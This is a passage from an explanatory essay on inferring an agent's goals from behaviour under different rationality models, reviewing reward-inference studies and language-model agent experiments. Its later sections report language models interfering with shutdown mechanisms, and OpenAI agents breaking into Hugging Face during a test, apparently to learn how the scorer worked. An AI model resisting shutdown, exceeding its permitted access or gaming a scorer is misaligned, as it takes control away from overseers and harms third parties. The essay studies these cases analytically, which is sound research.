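Chan and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in 2021. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states gave rewards, and each reward could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. They simulated an agent with each bias in their catalogue, at many strengths, and recorded 3, 15 or 30 steps of its behavior. The observer started with equal probabilities for all 64 reward functions and updated them exactly by Bayes's rule.

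The score for each inference was its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer finally gives to the true reward function. An observer who ignores the behavior gives the true function a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16. An observer who is certain of the true function scores 0, and one who gives it a probability of 1/1000 scores 6.9.

When the observer knew the agent's bias, the bias often made the agent's goals easier to infer. Every type of bias except prospect bias, which makes losses feel larger than gains, had some strength at which 30 steps of biased behavior revealed more about the agent's goals than 30 steps of rational behavior. Suppose one action is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 2. A rational agent always takes the second action, so the observer never learns which value it has. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it 73%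 of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2, so the observer can infer the value from how often the agent takes it.

A driving simulation gave a similar result. A car had to merge into a lane with slower traffic, and the observer considered four possibilities for how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 from guessing. Drivers who planned only 3 steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which lowered the log loss to 0.690.

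The results above assume that the observer has the right model of the agent. When the observer instead treated every agent as a Boltzmann agent with β = 10, inference became far worse, sometimes worse than ignoring the behavior. Using the wrong model affected inference much more than which bias the agent had.

In one of their examples, a short-sighted agent stands on a 5 × 5 grid of ice with two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, and walks to the bottom one. A Boltzmann agent would do this only if the bottom reward was not worth much less than the top one. But the short-sighted agent looks at most four steps ahead and can't see the top reward from where it stands, so its walk is not evidence of what the top reward is worth.

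A simplified calculation shows the effect of the error. It treats the walk as a single choice between a near reward worth N and a far reward worth F, ignoring the distances and the risk of slipping. N and F are whole numbers, with 25 equally likely pairs of values. A short-sighted agent goes to the near reward whenever N is at least 1, which is true of 20 pairs. The observer assumes β = 10 and gives this choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(10(F − N))).

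| Real values | Number of pairs | Log loss under the Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| Near reward worth more | 10 | 2.5 |
| Equal | 4 | 3.2 |
| Far reward worth 1 more | 3 | 12.5 |
| Far reward worth 2 more | 2 | 22.5 |
| Far reward worth 3 more | 1 | 32.5 |

The average score is 7.7, whereas an observer who ignored the walk would score 3.2 and one with the correct short-sighted model would score 3.0. The Boltzmann observer correctly identifies the more valuable reward in half of the pairs and is wrong in only six, but it is almost certain in those six too. Trying other values of β would not have exposed the problem, because the inference favors the near reward for every β above 0.

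An observer can avoid this with an imperfect model. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed a Boltzmann agent. An observer who got the type slightly wrong, by mistaking a short-sighted agent's fixed horizon for steep discounting or the reverse, also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. This gives some support to the view that false models can agree for a good reason, since both models of short-sightedness share the feature that matters, although the researchers knew which feature mattered because they had built it into the agent.

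### How a wrong model can still find the best place

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) includes more encouraging results about false models. Its experiments used simulated demonstrators in random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. The six demonstrators were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that misjudged the risk of slipping, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

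Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. With an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behavior, the rewards inferred from the optimal demonstrator scored 98.1%. Those inferred from the five biased demonstrators without noise scored between 87.5% and 98.9%, although the assumed model was false for all five. Those inferred from the demonstrator whose only fault was Boltzmann noise scored only 8.7%.

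These results look more favorable than Chan and colleagues' partly because the two groups measured different things. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where it is, and a planner who knows that can earn nearly as much reward as possible. The short-sighted demonstrator, which may never reach the best square, gave the lowest of the five scores. Chan and colleagues used log loss, which depends on the probability the observer assigns to the entire reward function, including the value of places the agent never visits. An observer could earn 95% of the available reward and still have a poor log loss.

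A false model of rationality may be good enough to identify a person's favorite option but quite unreliable for ranking the rest. Agreement between false models should therefore count for more as evidence about the favorite than about the rest of the ranking, at least for agents that usually get what they want eventually.

### False models that agree on the wrong goal

A rationality model also includes an assumption about which options the agent was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because it was the only one they noticed. An observer who thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

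Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person had, using four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal square. A simulated person picked the best route from one list, and the observer inferred the person's goals from that choice while assuming a different list. The researchers ran 24 cases for each of five kinds of mismatch between the lists and measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on this inference instead of the one from the correct list.

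| Is the best route really open to the person? | How the observer's list differs from the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacks | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacks | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list usually did no harm. A negative figure means the error happened to help. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns any harmful case into an equally helpful one. The last row has a high average because a few cases had very high regret, up to 24.7. In such cases the person may have chosen the worst route on the observer's list, and the observer then infers the opposite of what the person wants.

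Freedman and colleagues illustrate the last two rows by interpreting the same demonstration with two different lists. A version with made-up numbers shows the reasoning. A person dislikes both walking and lava, and can take only route A or route B. They choose A.

| Route | Steps | Lava squares | Open to the person | On observer 1's list | On observer 2's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
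| B | 10 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 10 | 1 | No | No | Yes |

Observer 1 sees the person prefer A to B and correctly concludes that they dislike lava. But the person also seems to prefer A to C, so observer 1 concludes that they like long walks. Observer 2 draws the same conclusion about long walks, but the person seems to choose A over D, so observer 2 also concludes that they like lava.

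In Freedman and colleagues' example, too, the two lists led to the same false conclusion, that the person wanted to spend longer in the grid, and to opposite conclusions about lava. An observer who kept only the conclusions the two models shared would have kept the error and discarded the correct conclusion about lava, the only thing either model got right. Both lists included shorter routes that the person could not take, and comparing the lists would not have revealed this. Freedman and colleagues chose the example to illustrate how badly inference can fail, so it shows that models can agree on an error, but not that they commonly do.

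They suggest that observers should lean toward long lists of options, because leaving out real options can lead to the worst errors. But long lists can also cause errors. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, all of which crossed lava. The observer's list also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this one addition led to a regret of 0.666.

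### One set of human choices, two goals

People often tell a learning system what they want by saying which of two short clips of behavior is better. The system then infers a reward function that explains these comparisons, which requires a model of how people judge clips. Under the usual model, called partial return, people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that preferences instead depend on regret, which is how much each clip reduces the best result still achievable.

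Suppose a walker loses one point for every step until it gets home, six steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps toward home, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips lose 2 points, so the partial return model predicts that people will be evenly split. But the first clip leaves the walker four steps from home, for a total loss of 6, the best possible result. The second leaves it eight steps from home, for a total loss of at least 10, so its regret is 4. If the log-odds equal the difference in regret, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a similar example and suggests that most readers will probably side with the regret model.

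An observer who sees a 98% preference for the two steps toward home over the two steps away will infer different reward functions depending on the assumed model. Under the partial return model, the steps toward home must themselves be worth 4 points more than the steps away. Under the regret model, every step can still have a reward of −1.

In this example, potential shaping connects the two. Let V(s) be the best total achievable from state s. Without discounting or chance, a step from s to s′ with reward r has a regret of V(s) − r − V(s′), so minus the regret is

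r + V(s′) − V(s)

which is the true reward plus a shaping term. With unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible reward function, the observer who wrongly assumes partial return would infer this shaped reward and recommend the same route home. Real observers have limited data and often restrict the form of the reward function. The 2022 paper reports that the choice of preference model does affect how well the learned rewards perform, and that the regret model did better with comparisons made by real people.

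*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that the two models predict the same preferences when both clips start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, such as these comparisons.) Each clip's regret is then V(start) minus its partial return, and V(start) cancels in the comparison. In a test that used only clips of this kind, the models would agree completely even if both were wrong. Clips that stop partway through the task can make their predictions differ.

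Researchers who use human data must decide what to treat as the right answer. Evans and colleagues tested their model of tempted and misinformed agents by comparing its conclusions with those of people who had watched the same behavior. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations for an agent's route, knowing that the agent had accurate information and had earlier gone to the vegetarian café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

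In another experiment, with 71 people, the agent might have been misinformed. Some participants saw it take a long route to the café, past a closed noodle shop. The agent might have wanted to go to the café and taken this route to avoid the donut shop, or it might have wanted noodles and gone to the café only after finding the noodle shop closed. When the agent's beliefs were unknown, both people and the model ranked false beliefs above self-control as an explanation.

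A third group of 50 people saw the agent visit the donut shop twice and the café once. In this group, 54% (±7) thought it preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. The margin of error includes an even split, so the result only weakly supports the model's answer. It is stronger evidence that people don't simply assume an agent wants whatever it chooses most often. The experiments measure whether the model agrees with human judges, who may share its mistakes. Evans and colleagues called for better standards to replace human judgment.

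### Learning the model instead of assuming it

Because a wrong model can do so much harm, researchers have tried to learn from data how an agent plans. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's policy from a grid and a reward function. They then adjusted the reward function until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's behavior in a new grid.

To separate the planner from the reward, Shah and colleagues first assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the sign-reversed pair, so they tried two alternatives for a second assumption. In one, they gave the method the true reward for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they started with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

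They compared both versions with networks trained to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann agent. The figures are percentages of the maximum reward.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from a near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
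| Naive hyperbolic with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the network planned imperfectly, which reduced performance substantially. With the optimal demonstrator, the learned planner recovered about 87%, against 98.1% for the exact planner. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that learning the planner would need better networks to become practical.

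When they trained the planner and the rewards together without the near-optimal start, they recovered only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this version best predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in grids with the same rewards and different walls, getting 72.4% right. The exact planner, which had recovered 98.1% of the reward, got only 25.7% right. (Even a correct model gets many predictions wrong, because several actions are often equally good.) The 2.6% was also the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the network stored almost everything it learned in the planner rather than in the reward. An observer who chose among these methods by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that recovered the least information about the goal.

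*Supervised Reward Inference* has since improved on these results by dropping the planner. Its method trains a network to predict rewards directly from behavior, using examples of behavior paired with known rewards. For every demonstrator in Shah and colleagues' test, the method came close to the maximum and matched or beat their known-rewards version.

The method also worked on simulated robot arms, with training data from 1,280 tasks. In one test, the demonstration showed the arm only reaching toward where an object should go, without picking the object up. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, against 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstration made no progress.

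Some of the simulated arms consistently reached for the wrong place, and the most extreme reached for the mirror image of the goal. The network handled these consistent errors well because it could learn to reverse them. It did worse when the behavior was very noisy. A task with a known goal revealed the value-reversing agent in the same way.

The method's inferences provably approach the best possible ones as the training data grow, but only if the new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training behavior. That assumption replaces the rationality model. If the training agents always knew what was in the packages and the new agent confuses one package with another, the network will draw the wrong conclusions from its choices, just as an observer with the wrong model would. Collecting enough known rewards may also be difficult outside a simulator. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled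 states in each, the score on an easier reaching task fell from 0.93 to 0.50.

Most of these studies treat an agent's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that are still learning what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. It proves theorems and reports no experiments.

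A weaker assumption is that the agent has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward it loses by not always taking the best option shrinks toward zero. The observer can then do well by guessing that the agent's latest choice is its favorite. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the agent's own loss. But the observer can't learn how much the agent likes anything else. Someone who likes thrillers best and always watches them has no regret, whether they find comedies nearly as good or hate them.

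A stronger assumption is that the agent becomes a Boltzmann agent as its estimates of its own rewards improve. The observer can then calculate the differences in value between options from how often the agent chooses each one. Suppose a viewer watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more than comedies and ln(60/10) ≈ 1.79 more than documentaries. The observer needs to know β to get the scale right, and also needs to know that the viewer's estimates are converging on the truth. If the viewer is still exploring, the 30% may show only that they haven't finished trying comedies.

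All these methods get their accuracy from information that the behavior doesn't contain, such as known rewards, an assumption that the agent is near-optimal, or a theory of how the agent learns. With enough of this information, an observer can use one learned model of the agent's rationality and rely less on agreement among several assumed models.

### A test of whether agreement tracks the truth

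None of these studies measured whether an inferred goal is more likely to be right when several false models agree on it, and there may be no published study that has. Chan and colleagues compared each model's inference with the truth, but not with the other models' inferences. Shah and colleagues came closer. For the overconfident demonstrator with noise, assuming optimality recovered 7.0% of the reward and assuming a Boltzmann agent recovered 84.1%. The two inferred rewards must often have led to different behavior, so an observer who compared them would have seen that something was wrong. For the underconfident demonstrator with noise, the scores were 86.7% and 91.3%. Both scores are high, but averages don't show whether the two models picked out the same squares.

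Simulated agents like Chan and colleagues' would be enough to test directly whether agreement among rationality models indicates that an inferred goal is right. A researcher would generate many records of behavior, each from an agent with a known goal and a known bias, and analyze each record with every rationality model except the one that produced it. All the models applied to a record would then be false, as they usually are in practice. The researcher would count how many models favor the same goal and check how often that goal is right at each level of agreement.

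Agreement between models might predict accuracy only because some records are easy to interpret. Almost any model will confidently infer the same goal from a long record of an agent walking past one reward to reach another, and one model's confidence might have predicted its accuracy just as well. The test should therefore compare records on which a single model is equally confident and check whether agreement from the other models still predicts accuracy. It should also compare agreement across ten values of β with agreement across ten different kinds of bias. If the sceptics are right about near-duplicates, agreement across the ten values of β should barely improve the prediction.

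The mix of agents also affects how often the models are right when they agree. In the simplified ice example, suppose the observer uses Boltzmann models with several values of β, and the two rewards are never equal. Whenever the agent walks to the near reward, all the models imply that this reward is worth more. That is correct in 10 of 16 cases (63%) if every agent is short-sighted, in 20 of 26 (77%) if half are short-sighted and half are optimal, and in every case if all are optimal. The models agree completely in all three populations, so the difference in accuracy comes from how many agents fall outside the set of models, which is e in the Bayesian calculation.

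A single figure for how often the goals that models agree on are correct would therefore mean little. A more useful test would vary the share of agents whose bias is unlike that of any model in the set, including agents with false beliefs or missing options, and measure how quickly accuracy falls as that share grows.

Researchers could run a version with people by giving them a goal, such as steering a simulated craft to a marked spot. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, several groups have used tasks with known rewards to estimate how people err. The participants might also want to finish quickly or avoid effort, so researchers would know their goals less exactly than a simulated agent's. But the participants' mistakes would be real, including some that nobody has modeled.

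## Whether the usual rationality models cover trained AI systems

Agreement between rationality models is weak evidence about an agent's goals if none of the models describes how the agent chooses. The usual models of error come mostly from research on people, which has found, for example, that they discount the future too steeply and feel losses more than gains. A language-model agent works differently. A program describes a situation to the model in text, carries out the action the model writes, and repeats. Nobody has shown that such an agent's errors resemble human ones.

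If an observer thinks there is only a 0.5 probability that the usual rationality models come close to describing a trained AI system, a goal with a probability of 0.95 under all of those models is guaranteed an overall probability of only 0.475 (0.5 × 0.95).

### How a language-model agent may choose

The usual models leave out at least four possibilities:

- The agent may misread an instruction and pursue what it wrongly takes its user to want.
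- It may act on a false belief about its surroundings, like the agent that mixed up the packages.
- It may imitate a pattern from its training. A model trained on many descriptions of games may pick up a key because players in such descriptions usually do.
- It may have no stable goal, so that a change of wording changes what it pursues.

Suppose the prompt always lists item X before item Y, and the agent takes the first item on the list. It will choose X every time, whatever its goal, and the usual rationality models will all favor GX. Listing Y first would reveal the habit, because the agent would then choose Y.

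### Steps that suit the wrong map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made checks of this kind on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They showed it a full grid as text and told it to move to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floor to mazes. They compared the model with an optimal agent, so a step counted as right only if it lay on a shortest route.

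On average, about 87% of the steps were correct. Accuracy fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 67% in mazes. Mirroring or rotating the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so a habit such as always heading right can't explain the agent's success.

The conclusion that the agent is trying to reach the goal square would still hold under several other rationality models. An agent that acts noisily, plans only a few steps ahead or has a slightly wrong map could make more mistakes in large or crowded grids, as this one did.

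Putting a key in the grid made the agent's goal less clear. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps led toward the key. In a different grid, where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs.

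An observer who assumes an optimal or a Boltzmann agent would probably infer that the agent puts some value on the key, as with the second square in Amin and Singh's maze. But Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the usual rationality models would all lead the observer to infer a desire for keys only because none of them allows for imitation.

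Arghal and colleagues also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict what each square contained from the model's internal activity. It got around 70% of the squares right. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, but it often missed walls.

They treated the probe's output as the agent's map and worked out the best steps on it. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

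This conclusion depends more heavily on the rationality model because it assumes that the agent plans well on its own map. An agent that sometimes steps at random would also take some steps that happen to suit a wrong map, especially on open floor, where two of the four directions are often right. The 57.9% would support the conclusion only if it were well above the share expected from such random steps.

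If the agent follows the decoded map, that map should explain its steps better than the real grid does, but the decoded map explained 82.5% of the steps and the real grid about 87%. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they had reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a step to count as right.

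In early tests with partly hidden grids, the agent, gpt-oss-20b, made another kind of error. It retraced its path, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked and returned to known dead ends. In their written reasoning, both models focused on the next step and did not consider their past moves, although gpt-oss-20b had its full history in the prompt. An observer using only the usual rationality models would have to treat this behavior as noise or infer that the agent likes dead ends.

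### Values inferred from a language model's moves

Several of the same researchers then applied IRL to gpt-oss-20b in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They recorded 3,194 moves from 200 runs through one 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They assumed a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 that compares the values of the states one step ahead. They computed these values from the model's internal activity in each state and adjusted them to make the recorded moves as probable as possible. The agent can still be far-sighted, because the value of the next state can reflect what the agent expects to reach from there.

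In states not used for fitting, this model predicted 45.2% of the moves that the agent made after reasoning and 29.2% of the moves that it had to make immediately, without reasoning. Guessing among four directions would get 25%.

These low figures could be the fault of the fitting method, so Okcu and colleagues tested the method on an optimal planner's moves. In a grid with four rooms, replacing the language model's moves with the planner's raised the accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The method can therefore recover a consistent ordering of states when the moves follow one. The language model's moves either don't follow such an ordering closely or are very noisy.

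Okcu and colleagues then measured how far the agent's actions departed from its apparent beliefs and values. Suppose the agent sees a 70% chance that it is in a place where going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0, and a 30% chance that it is in a place where these values are reversed. Going right is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average, and going left is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the agent goes left, its belief-action gap is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8.

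The average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after it, but the agent's position became harder to decode. The probe's best guess was within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs and preferences without giving it a better estimate of its position.

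They report that the gap also fell at every other value of β they tried, but this agreement was almost certain in advance. Since β only sets the scale of the inferred values, doubling it would roughly halve both gaps, to about 0.23 and 0.13, and the second would still be smaller. (A penalty on large weights in the fitting keeps the halving from being exact.)

A more informative check would change the assumption about what the agent wants, which varying β doesn't do. Okcu and colleagues inferred one set of values from the moves made without reasoning and another from the moves made after it. An observer who assumes the agent wants the same things in both conditions would fit one set of values to all the moves, and the gap might then fall by less, or not at all.

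Their other experiments suggest that the agent may choose quite differently. They described one situation to the model and added part of the reasoning it had written in another. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the other situation, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had chosen in the situation described. In a second experiment, they added a one-sentence claim that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

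Such a sentence doesn't change the grid, so a rationality model in which choices depend only on the value of the next state can't explain the switch. A better model might assume that the agent acts on its most recent reasoning. Its moves would then reveal a goal only to the extent that its reasoning stayed consistent with one goal.

### Whether there is one goal to find

So far, the question has been which goal an agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property of a system. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular modeling framework fits the system.

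An agent's behavior may not show how specific its goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) encountered a version of this problem with a measure based on how well a goal predicts behavior. They rewarded an agent for reaching any part of a goal region, and the best policy always headed for the nearer squares. That policy did just as well on a narrower goal that included only those squares. Because fewer policies do well on the narrower goal, success on it counted as stronger evidence of goal-directedness, although the reward covered the whole region.

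Other agents add to the difficulty. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it can't tell whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, the first mouse has to model how the other reasons about it, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation this requires grows exponentially.

They also doubt that goals can be identified from a system's internals, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because running the networks on examples from both tasks might well have told them apart. The classifiers also used only raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues decoded a network's activity in a particular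 situation.

If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, the claim that an agent has goal G may be neither true nor false, and it makes little sense to ask how probable the claim becomes when different rationality models agree on it. An observer could still report what several descriptions share, for instance that the mouse goes to cheese when it can, whether it is described as wanting that piece or any piece. Rajcic and Søgaard accept goal attributions as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the attributions in suitable settings.

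### Self-preservation or an unclear instruction

A dispute over shutdown shows how much inferred goals can depend on the assumed model of the agent. In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism after learning, partway through a series of math problems, that continuing would shut down the machine. Some did so even when told to allow the shutdown.

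If an agent understood that instruction and knew it took priority, interfering suggests that the agent wanted something else more, perhaps its own survival. Assuming that the agent is optimal, or Boltzmann-rational at any β, would support that inference. But the user had also told the models to finish the problems. An agent that wanted only to follow instructions, and wasn't sure which had priority, might behave the same way.

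In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers tested this second explanation by running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version of the task. They counted any response other than immediately allowing the shutdown as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around first. With an instruction to allow shutdown, the model complied in 84% of runs. It complied in every run when the researchers made clear that this instruction took priority over all others.

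They then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should have strengthened any drive to survive. It still complied in every run, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs. In another version, the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models still complied every time.

| Explanation of the interference | Instruction clearly has priority | Model also faces replacement | Shutdown comes after the task |
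|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drive to survive | Interferes | Interferes, perhaps more | Interferes |
| Unsure which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Wants to finish the task, but puts clear instructions first | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| What the three models did | Complied | Complied | Complied |

The experiments count heavily against a strong drive to survive, at least in this setting. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. But the experiments don't distinguish between the other two explanations. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued for the last one, that the model recognizes that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing but gives this less weight than an explicit instruction. The same reasoning could lead to other harmful behavior that nobody has explicitly forbidden. One of the researchers replied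 that wanting to finish a particular task is not evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

Palisade's own results were less clear-cut. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reported that clearer instructions reduced the interference but didn't end it. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own setup and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. They took this as further evidence that behavior is very sensitive to wording, but accepted that both sets of results are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation.

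Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. It maintains that several models sometimes interfere with shutdown, but describes them as doing so to complete a task. It also reports that the instruction's clarity and its position in the prompt matter. The two groups still disagree about how far clear wording solves the problem, but much less about the motive.

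The models may also have suspected a test. In the version with an 84% compliance rate, Gemini wondered in 89% of the non-compliant runs whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. If it didn't believe the threat, we can't infer much from its interference or its compliance about what it would do to survive.

### A motive inferred from recorded reasoning

Sometimes rival explanations differ over what an agent hoped to gain from a single act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that they did this to steal the test's solutions. But METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*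 (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Either motive could have led to the break-in, so the act alone couldn't show which one the agents had. METR's evidence included the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave for joining in. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials. The judgment therefore describes the main motive across many agents and doesn't attribute one goal to them all.

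The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. METR warns that these agents were often unreliable and may have described the behavior too charitably. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

### Evidence that people seldom provide

Researchers can put a language model in exactly the same situation a thousand times, with no memory of earlier runs, which is rarely possible with a person. This lets them learn almost its complete policy for that situation. But if the model misreads an instruction the same way every time, more runs will only make a wrong inference about its goals look more certain.

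Being able to rerun a model doesn't make β obvious either, even though users can set how randomly the model picks its words. Arghal and colleagues found that once gpt-oss-20b has finished reasoning, it gives its chosen action a probability close to 1. They therefore had to estimate how random its choices were by counting its actions over many runs.

Researchers can also choose the environment. They have rotated the grids and removed the conflict between finishing the task and shutting down. This gives them nearly the control that Amin and Singh's procedure requires, but the procedure also requires optimal behavior, which Arghal and colleagues consider unlikely in language models. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently outside it.

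A developer knows what it rewarded in training, which can make some goals more plausible than others. But a system may learn something its developer didn't intend, such as an association between keys and progress. Training on behavior alone also can't rule out the sign-reversed agent, because it earns the same reward as the sensible one. Outsiders usually know much less about the training. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate how the motives behind serious incidents arose from training and deployment, ideally with independent researchers.

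A system's internal activity could in principle show whether it looks for its best option or its worst, which its behavior can't show. But a probe may find information that the system doesn't use. Okcu and colleagues could predict from gpt-oss-20b's internal activity how decided it was about its next action, but pushing that activity toward a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Even replacing the whole internal state over a stretch of 12 words or word fragments produced the intended action in at most 20.8% of cases. They may have edited the wrong place, so this doesn't show that the model ignores the information.

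The transplant experiment showed that written reasoning influences what the model does, but some of it comes too late to affect the choice. In the median decision, gpt-oss-20b's preferred action stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. A motive that first appears in the second half may therefore explain a choice the model had already made.

These sources of evidence are stronger together. In the shutdown experiments, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing its task or saving its progress, and the failures stopped when the researchers changed the instruction. The reasoning could have been misleading, and the new wording could have worked for some other reason, but it is less likely that both happened and supported the same explanation. The agreement is between separate observations, like the different measurements of Avogadro's number, rather than between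 several models applied to one record. The two observations could still share an error if Gemini believed throughout that the shutdown was only a test.
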